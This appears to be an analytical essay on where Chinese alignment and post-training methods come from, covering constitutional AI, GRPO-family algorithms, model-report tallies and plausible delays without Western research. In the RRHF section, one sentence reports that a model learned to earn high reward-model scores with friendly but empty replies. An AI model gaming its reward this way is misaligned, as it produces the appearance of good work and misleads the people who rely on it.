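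One Chinese model can be a useful teacher for another. In an experiment, training that previous model on examples derived from R1 raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2 percent, though its answers became about twice as long.

DeepSeek used its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO. Automatic checks scored answers in mathematics and code, and a reward model built from V3 scored other answers. Anthropic's constitutional AI is the only outside method that the post-training section of the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report credits with shaping the model's behaviour.

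V3 and GLM-5 therefore differ more in how much they took from other Chinese companies than in how much they took from the West. In 2024 DeepSeek relied mainly on its own work. By 2026 Zhipu could combine DeepSeek's algorithm and attention design with Ant Group's correction and a clipping setting first published by ByteDance and its partners.

#### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, critiques its answer using one of the principles, and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. The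 developer trains a reward model on these choices and then uses reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In Anthropic's version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

#### What DeepSeek did with it

DeepSeek writes that it used "the constitutional AI approach" to train its V3 model on open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, and cites Anthropic's paper. V3 judged answers several times, and DeepSeek used the votes as feedback to train V3 itself. This corresponds to the second stage of Anthropic's method. DeepSeek doesn't mention the first stage's critiques and revisions.

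V3 was good enough for this job. RewardBench, an American test, presents pairs of answers whose better member is known and measures how often a judge picks it:

| Judge | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six votes | 89.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, single vote | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 86.7 |

If V3's mistakes had been random, a majority of six votes would have raised its accuracy from 87 percent to about 98. The actual gain was less than three points, so V3 must have made mostly the same mistakes each time. Voting removes random errors but not a consistent bias, and training a model on its own verdicts may then strengthen that bias.

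DeepSeek reports that constitutional AI considerably improved V3's results in subjective evaluations, but gives no comparison with and without it. It also says that adding "constitutional inputs" can steer the model in the direction they describe, but doesn't publish any of them. Outsiders therefore know that DeepSeek adopted the idea, but not which principles it used or whether any were political.

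DeepSeek got the idea of using AI feedback from Anthropic but needed little else from the company. In 2023, Tsinghua researchers had depended on GPT-4 to score the UltraFeedback dataset. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek's own model judged about as well as GPT-4o. American companies could no longer have stopped DeepSeek from using AI feedback by cutting off access to their models, and Anthropic's paper on the method had been public for two years.

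### Thirteen model reports

One developer's choices may be unusual, so a wider sample is useful. Pan, who counted which methods reach the open training frameworks, also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. They date from January 2025 to June 2026. Ten come from Chinese developers and three from American ones. Pan looked for the same 13 widely included methods, most of them refinements of GRPO:

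| Model | Developer | Training system | Methods stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | in-house | none |
| Llama-Nemotron | NVIDIA | NeMo-Aligner | none |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | not stated | CISPO, which it introduced; three methods from DAPO |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | in-house | none |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | in-house | none |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu and Tsinghua | slime | two methods from DAPO |
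| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Meituan | in-house | two methods from DAPO and variants of two more; Dr. GRPO |
| Ring-1T | Ant Group | AReaL | masked importance sampling, which it introduced |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | in-house | a variant of rollout routing replay |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Meituan | in-house | GSPO |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | in-house | CISPO |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | NeMo-RL | masked importance sampling |
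| Ling and Ring 2.6 | Ant Group | AReaL | a variant of masked importance sampling |

Seven of the 13 models were trained on in-house systems, and six of those seven are Chinese. The ten Chinese reports state ten uses of methods on the list, excluding variants and methods that a report itself introduced. None of the methods used is known to be American. Nine of the uses are of Chinese methods, including seven from DAPO, and the tenth is of Dr. GRPO, from Singapore.

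This supports the view that Chinese post-training now draws mostly on Chinese work, but the test favours that result. Only two of the 13 methods are probably American. Truncated importance sampling, by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft, dates from August 2025, and NVIDIA's GDPO from January 2026, so several of these models came too early to use either. The list also includes only reinforcement learning algorithms published in 2025 or later. A Chinese company could have based its safety training on an Anthropic paper without it appearing in this count.

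The better evidence is what companies chose when they had alternatives. MiniMax tried DAPO's higher clipping limit for M1 and didn't keep it. Ant Group tried truncated importance sampling for Ring-1T but used its own method instead. Both companies compared new algorithms by experiment, which takes more skill than copying an existing one.

NVIDIA is the only American developer in the table that states it used a method on the list. Its 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, uses masked importance sampling, which Pan tentatively traces to Ant Group's Ring-1T. Zhipu used IcePop, Ant Group's version of the method, for GLM-5. Zhipu and NVIDIA were thus drawing on the same Chinese work in early 2026.

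#### Why counting citations is not enough

A count of references by country could cover thousands of papers, but it would mix different kinds of use. At least 20 of the works that *GLM-5* cites are tests, most of them American, such as SWE-bench for repairing software and GPQA for science questions. A simple tally would make GLM-5 look heavily dependent on American research, even though the two works behind its basic reinforcement learning method, GRPO and IcePop, are both Chinese. To measure dependence in alignment alone, somebody would have to sort the references by how the developers used them, as the small tally of the compliance papers did.

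### Where ideas about conduct come from

Chinese laboratories may have become independent in algorithms, which determine how training changes a model, while still waiting for American laboratories to supply ideas about conduct. Those ideas concern what the developer trains the model to do, such as which rules it should follow and how it should weigh them.

The acknowledged borrowing supports this. DeepSeek took constitutional AI from Anthropic. Alibaba had earlier borrowed Anthropic's idea of making preference pairs from written principles and used it for Qwen2. Zhipu's term for AI feedback, RLAIF, also comes from Anthropic's constitutional AI paper. These companies credit no comparable Chinese idea about conduct.

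There are exceptions outside the companies. Peking University's Safe RLHF treats harm as a limit rather than one more quality to trade off, which is an idea about how a model should behave as well as an algorithm. Chinese researchers have also written their own definitions of political harm, which no American laboratory could have supplied.

The evidence that Chinese developers still depend on Western alignment publications is weaker. Constitutional AI dates from 2022, and neither *GLM-4.5* nor *GLM-5* credits a newer American method for teaching a model rules of conduct. The obvious candidate is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, but the post-training section of *GLM-5* doesn't mention it. Deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model on the text of its safety rules, so that the model works out which rule applies before it answers. Zhejiang University and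 Huawei did something similar when they trained their version of DeepSeek-R1 on safe answers with reasoning. They cite no research, so they may have copied OpenAI or reached the idea separately.

Omissions from company reports are weak evidence here, because companies say so little about safety training. Zhipu lists three aims for GLM-5's conversational training: correct answers, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks such as writing or translation. Safety isn't on the list, although annotators had judged it for GLM-4.5. Yet GLM-4.7, which came between the two, gave mostly compliant answers when Tongji University tested it on Chinese content rules. Zhipu probably trains its models to follow those rules but doesn't describe the method in its reports.

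Outsiders could learn more by testing the models. GLM-5's weights are public, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers could ask it several hundred questions about weapons, crime and Chinese politics and check how often its reasoning refers to written rules. Frequent references would suggest the kind of training OpenAI described. If the references appeared only for political questions, Zhipu would more likely have developed that part of the training for China's regulators.

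## Would Chinese developers have invented these methods anyway?

Chinese developers now get most new training algorithms from one another, but those algorithms derive from RLHF, which OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published. There is only indirect evidence of what Chinese developers would have invented without those papers. Chinese and Western researchers have several times published similar methods within months of each other, and DeepSeek matched a reasoning model whose training method OpenAI had kept secret. This suggests that withholding a single method delays a strong Chinese laboratory by months at most. It is much weaker evidence of how long Chinese developers would have taken to invent RLHF itself.

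### What would be missing, and from when?

The answer depends on what Western developers keep to themselves:

- One algorithm, such as DPO, while everything else stays public.
- The whole RLHF framework, starting with the first paper in 2017.
- The products. ChatGPT and o1 showed everyone what was possible, and other developers could train on their answers.

The answer also depends on when Western groups are assumed to stop publishing. A Chinese laboratory that had never seen an RLHF paper would be in a very different position from one that missed only the next paper in 2026. The thought experiment also has to assume that every Western group stops at once, because Stanford researchers may still publish a method that OpenAI keeps secret.

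The delay can then be defined as

$$D = T_{\mathrm{withheld}} - T_{\mathrm{published}}$$

where each $T$ is the date on which the first Chinese developer has a model of a given standard, for example one that follows its developer's rules as reliably as ChatGPT did in 2022. History supplies at most one of the two dates. Stanford published DPO, so nobody knows when Chinese developers would have managed without it. OpenAI withheld o1's method, so nobody knows how fast they would have been with it.

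Alibaba's schedule gives an idea of how long a delay would have to be to matter. From September 2023 to May 2025, the company described the post-training of a new Qwen generation about every five months. If a method had been delayed by less than five months, at most one generation would have gone without it, while a two-year delay would have affected about five.

### Ranking answers instead of running PPO

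A month before Stanford published DPO, researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua had already found a way to train on preferences without PPO. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, objected that PPO needs four models and a lot of tuning. They collected several answers to each prompt before training, from the model itself, from other models such as ChatGPT or from people, and had a reward model or raters score them. Let $r_i$ be the score of answer $i$ and $p_i$ the average log-probability per token that the language model gives it. The ranking loss is

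$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

so the model pays whenever it finds a worse answer more probable than a better one. Suppose three answers have scores of 3, 2 and 1 and average log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. The model has the first two in the wrong order, which costs 0.3, and the other two pairs cost nothing. A second term trains the model to imitate the best answer.

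To implement RRHF, Yuan and colleagues added about 30 lines to Stanford's Alpaca code, and training took four to six hours on eight NVIDIA A100 chips. In 100 comparisons on Anthropic's data, raters preferred RRHF's answer 27 times and PPO's 25 times, with 48 ties. RRHF had a familiar problem when the model wrote new answers during training. The model learned to get high scores from the reward model with friendly, empty replies, and the team had to bring back the KL penalty and the reference model to stop it.

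Google researchers published a close relative in May. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+) + \log P(y^-)\big)$$

for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, plus a term that keeps the model close to its supervised training. If the margin $\delta$ is 1 and the preferred answer's log-probability is only 0.4 higher, the loss is 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the pair has no further effect. Google trained a summarizer with 770 million parameters this way, using comparisons that OpenAI had released and an 11-billion-parameter model to rank new summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66 percent of the time, though they were slightly longer, and at equal length the two models were about level.

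The two methods are less independent than their dates suggest. SLiC-HF extends SLiC, a 2022 Google method for matching reference texts. Yuan and colleagues adapted their loss from BRIO, a 2022 summarization method from Yale and Carnegie Mellon, and a later version of their paper also cites SLiC. Both teams applied a known summarization technique to human preferences soon after ChatGPT made preferences a popular subject.

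RRHF would have been an imperfect substitute for DPO. DPO's loss is derived from the RLHF objective, whereas RRHF's loss was chosen because it worked. Alibaba used PPO and then DPO for its main models, even though its own researchers had invented RRHF. If Stanford had kept DPO secret, Alibaba could have stayed with PPO or improved RRHF, and its models would probably have been slightly worse or released slightly later.

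### Three replacements for the value model

The parallel is closer in reinforcement learning. The oldest relevant algorithm is REINFORCE, which the American computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to the answer's score minus a baseline, which is the expected score. PPO estimates this baseline with the value model. Between October 2023 and February 2024, three groups replaced that model with a simple calculation.

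The first was *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, Nanjing University and other institutions. They pointed out that PPO was designed for harder conditions than RLHF presents. In RLHF, a language model writes answers quickly, adding a token changes the text in a completely predictable way, and the score comes only at the end. ReMax therefore uses the score of the "greedy" answer as its baseline. The model writes this answer by always choosing the most probable token.

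Removing the value model saves about half of PPO's memory, which is more than the value model's share of the parameters, because training a model takes much more memory than running it. When the team tried to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on eight A100 chips with 40 gigabytes each, PPO ran out of memory but ReMax did not.

DeepSeek's GRPO followed in February 2024 with the average of a group as its baseline. In the same month, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, revived a method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) at the Canadian company Cohere. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) finds only slight differences between the baselines of the three methods. Their advantages for four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 are as follows:

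| Method | Baseline | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax, China, October 2023 | score of the greedy answer (here assumed wrong) | +1 | 0 |
| GRPO, China, February 2024 | average of the group, then division by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO, Canada, February 2024 | average of the other answers | +1 | −0.33 |

Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives exactly three quarters of RLOO's figures, so the two baselines differ in effect only by that constant factor.

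Ahmadian and colleagues also explained why such a simple method is enough. PPO limits large, noisy updates, which can ruin a model that starts from random behaviour. A pretrained language model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens, so such updates are rare. In their experiments, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. Plain REINFORCE's win rate was 3.2 to 20.3 percent higher than PPO's, depending on the model and dataset.

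GRPO and RLOO appeared too close together for either to have been based on the other. Ahmadian and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' use of extra samples as concurrent work. They credit the leave-one-out calculation to a 2019 paper by Wouter Kool and colleagues in Amsterdam, so a way to score an answer against others to the same prompt had already been public for five years. Chinese developers would still have had ReMax and GRPO if Cohere had published nothing, and Western developers could have used RLOO if DeepSeek had kept GRPO to itself.

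### All of them started from RLHF

These cases are good evidence that Chinese researchers can independently find variants of an existing framework, but hardly any evidence that they would have found the framework itself. Yuan and colleagues introduce RRHF as a simpler way to do what InstructGPT does, and test it on Meta's and Stanford's models using Anthropic's comparisons. Li and colleagues start from PPO as the standard algorithm for RLHF, and Shao and colleagues present GRPO as a variant of PPO. Each team removed part of a design that OpenAI had described, which is much easier than coming up with the design.

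Even if OpenAI had not published its work on RLHF, Chinese developers might still have developed the method from other papers. Translation researchers were experimenting with reinforcement learning from ratings by 2017. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly in Germany, trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human judgements and presented the work at a conference in Hong Kong. Yuan and colleagues cite it among the forerunners of RLHF. These papers make OpenAI's decision to publish less important, but they are mostly Western too, so they don't show that China could have developed RLHF without Western research.

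### What simultaneous invention can show

Sociologists have collected cases of independent invention like ReMax and RLOO for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention needs able people and existing knowledge, and becomes very likely once both are present. The steamboat, for example, became very likely once boats and steam engines existed.

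The knowledge behind GRPO was public in both countries, and its developers were evidently capable. RLHF's ingredients were public too. The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, REINFORCE from 1992 and the first GPT from 2018, but no Chinese group is known to have combined them before ChatGPT.

The lack of an independently invented Chinese version of RLHF is poor evidence that Chinese researchers couldn't have invented it. By the time Chinese laboratories had large language models, the RLHF papers were available, and reinventing the method would have been a waste of effort. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that many discoveries made by one person would have been made by several if the first publication hadn't led the others to give up. His argument is hard to test, however, because simultaneous discoveries are taken as support for it, while solitary ones can be explained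 as cases where the others gave up.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a thought experiment to illustrate how researchers can often make the same discovery independently and still miss many others that are ready to be made. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, on average 264 apples will have two or more men reaching for them, 368 will have one, and 368 will have none. ReMax, GRPO and RLOO appeared within five months of each other, which shows that the idea behind them was ready to be found and that many people were working on it. In 2021 far fewer people in China were working on RLHF.

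### How long did the followers take?

Release dates give a second kind of evidence.

| Western release | What outsiders had | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT paper, 4 March 2022 | the method | ChatGLM-6B, 14 March 2023 | 375 days |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | the product and InstructGPT's method | ChatGLM-6B, 14 March 2023 | 104 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | the product and a rough description | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |

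Chinese developers again moved quickly in 2024 after seeing a successful product, although this time OpenAI had not explained how to build it. The lag therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether developers have seen that something works as on whether they have read how to do it.

The two shorter lags measure different achievements. ChatGLM-6B was much weaker than ChatGPT, and Fudan's documented PPO recipe took more than seven months, but R1 roughly equalled o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

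The 130 days also limit how much OpenAI's secrecy could have delayed DeepSeek. If OpenAI had published the full method on the day it released o1-preview, DeepSeek would still have needed time to use it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the American research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, assumes that a new training run takes three months. On that assumption, the secrecy delayed DeepSeek by about 40 days. Even if DeepSeek could have used the method immediately, the delay was at most 130 days. It could have been longer only if OpenAI might otherwise have published before the release.

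DeepSeek was already using an internal version of R1 to train V3 in December 2024, so it had a working model earlier than R1's release date suggests. Moonshot's Kimi Team (2025) submitted *Kimi k1.5*, its own paper on scaling up reinforcement learning, on 22 January, two days after R1 was released. DeepSeek's success was therefore probably not just luck.

### Why was DeepSeek so fast?

The short lag has several possible explanations, and they lead to different conclusions about a world without Western research.

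o1 was an existence proof. Its release told competitors that the investment would pay off, and OpenAI added that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister had shown that it was possible. Its best example comes from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, and a small academic team came fairly close within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 percent on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. For reasoning models, Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

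Another explanation is that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's outputs. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" for this but gave no details. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply collect the full chains of thought. The replications Lewis Tunstall mentioned to Scientific American also suggest that DeepSeek didn't need them. Copying may have helped with other parts of R1, but it doesn't explain the model's reasoning well.

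DeepSeek's earlier work explains more. The company had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, so when o1 appeared it had the algorithm, the experience and a strong base model nearly ready. The 130 days cover only the last stage of work that had begun by February 2024 at the latest. A laboratory starting from nothing would have needed longer. In a post quoted by Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and "built them on top of other people's work".

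Finally, someone who knew OpenAI's method could have taken it to China. Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the ways ideas spread, but it also reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Young researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. No public evidence connects R1 to a former OpenAI employee.

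Prior work and the existence proof are enough to explain the speed without the other two factors. This supports the view that Chinese laboratories can do without a Western paper, but not that they can do without Western products, because the existence proof was a Western product.

### Epoch AI's case for dependence

Epoch AI thinks that the laboratories with the most computing power make most of the big innovations. Its examples are modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models, all from OpenAI and Google. The mechanism is plausible because AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only at a large scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Rich laboratories can also outbid others for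 talent.

Epoch AI acknowledges the counterargument that scarcity forces laboratories to look for savings, and that companies with cheap training runs can risk unusual designs. It gives GRPO as one example. But it expects this to matter less than the number of experiments a company can afford. It notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't have to do if copying were easy.

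This argument is stronger for who builds the most capable model than for who invents alignment techniques, because many of those techniques take little computing power to develop. DPO came from a university, and Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF on eight chips in an afternoon. A lack of computing power also doesn't easily explain why no Chinese RLHF appeared in 2022. Tsinghua had trained a 130-billion-parameter model by that summer, and OpenAI had shown that RLHF worked on a model a hundredth of that size.

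Epoch AI's list also shows only who came first. If OpenAI were always first and DeepSeek always followed four months later, OpenAI would get credit for every invention, whether DeepSeek would have made the same ones on its own within a year or two or would never have made them.

The argument is stronger for the future. American companies are building data centres on a scale that export controls make hard for Chinese companies to match, and Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening. Companies with the best models can also use them to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that this effect was not yet decisive but expected it to become so within a few years. If it does, future lags would be longer than past ones.

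### Plausible delays

The following ranges are judgements, not measurements. Each is an estimate of how much later the first Chinese developer would reach the same standard if all Western groups withheld the item.

| What is withheld | From | Plausible delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm, such as DPO | 2023 | none to 6 months | RRHF already existed, and PPO still worked |
| The method behind a product on sale, such as o1 | 2024 | none to 4 months | R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview |
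| The RLHF papers, but not ChatGPT | 2017 | 6 months to 2 years | Fudan needed over seven months after ChatGPT even with the papers |
| The RLHF papers, ChatGPT and similar products | 2017 | 1 to 5 years, possibly more | No Chinese group is known to have used RLHF on a language model before ChatGPT |
| The next alignment algorithm | 2026 | a few weeks to 6 months | Chinese institutions produced most of the recent algorithms in wide use |

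The range for the RLHF papers alone starts low because developers could have learned a good deal from ChatGPT itself. They could have fine-tuned their models on its answers, as Fudan did for MOSS, and had a chatbot that followed instructions before they understood how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. They would have lacked a way to improve on those answers, and finding one could have taken a second year.

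Taking away the products as well would have removed the demonstration, the free training examples and most of the commercial pressure. The effect would probably have differed between companies. Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax rely on American models' answers because they lack data of their own, while Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on their other businesses. The writer expects that losing those answers completely would be a temporary setback, since Chinese firms could start selling training data as American ones do. But that impression dates from 2026, when the market for such data was obvious, and without ChatGPT nobody in China would have known in 2023 that the data was worth paying for.

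Internal records would narrow the two RLHF ranges more than comparing more release dates would. If Baidu or Alibaba had been training language models on human comparisons in 2021 without publishing the results, even the longest delay in the table would shrink to a year or two.
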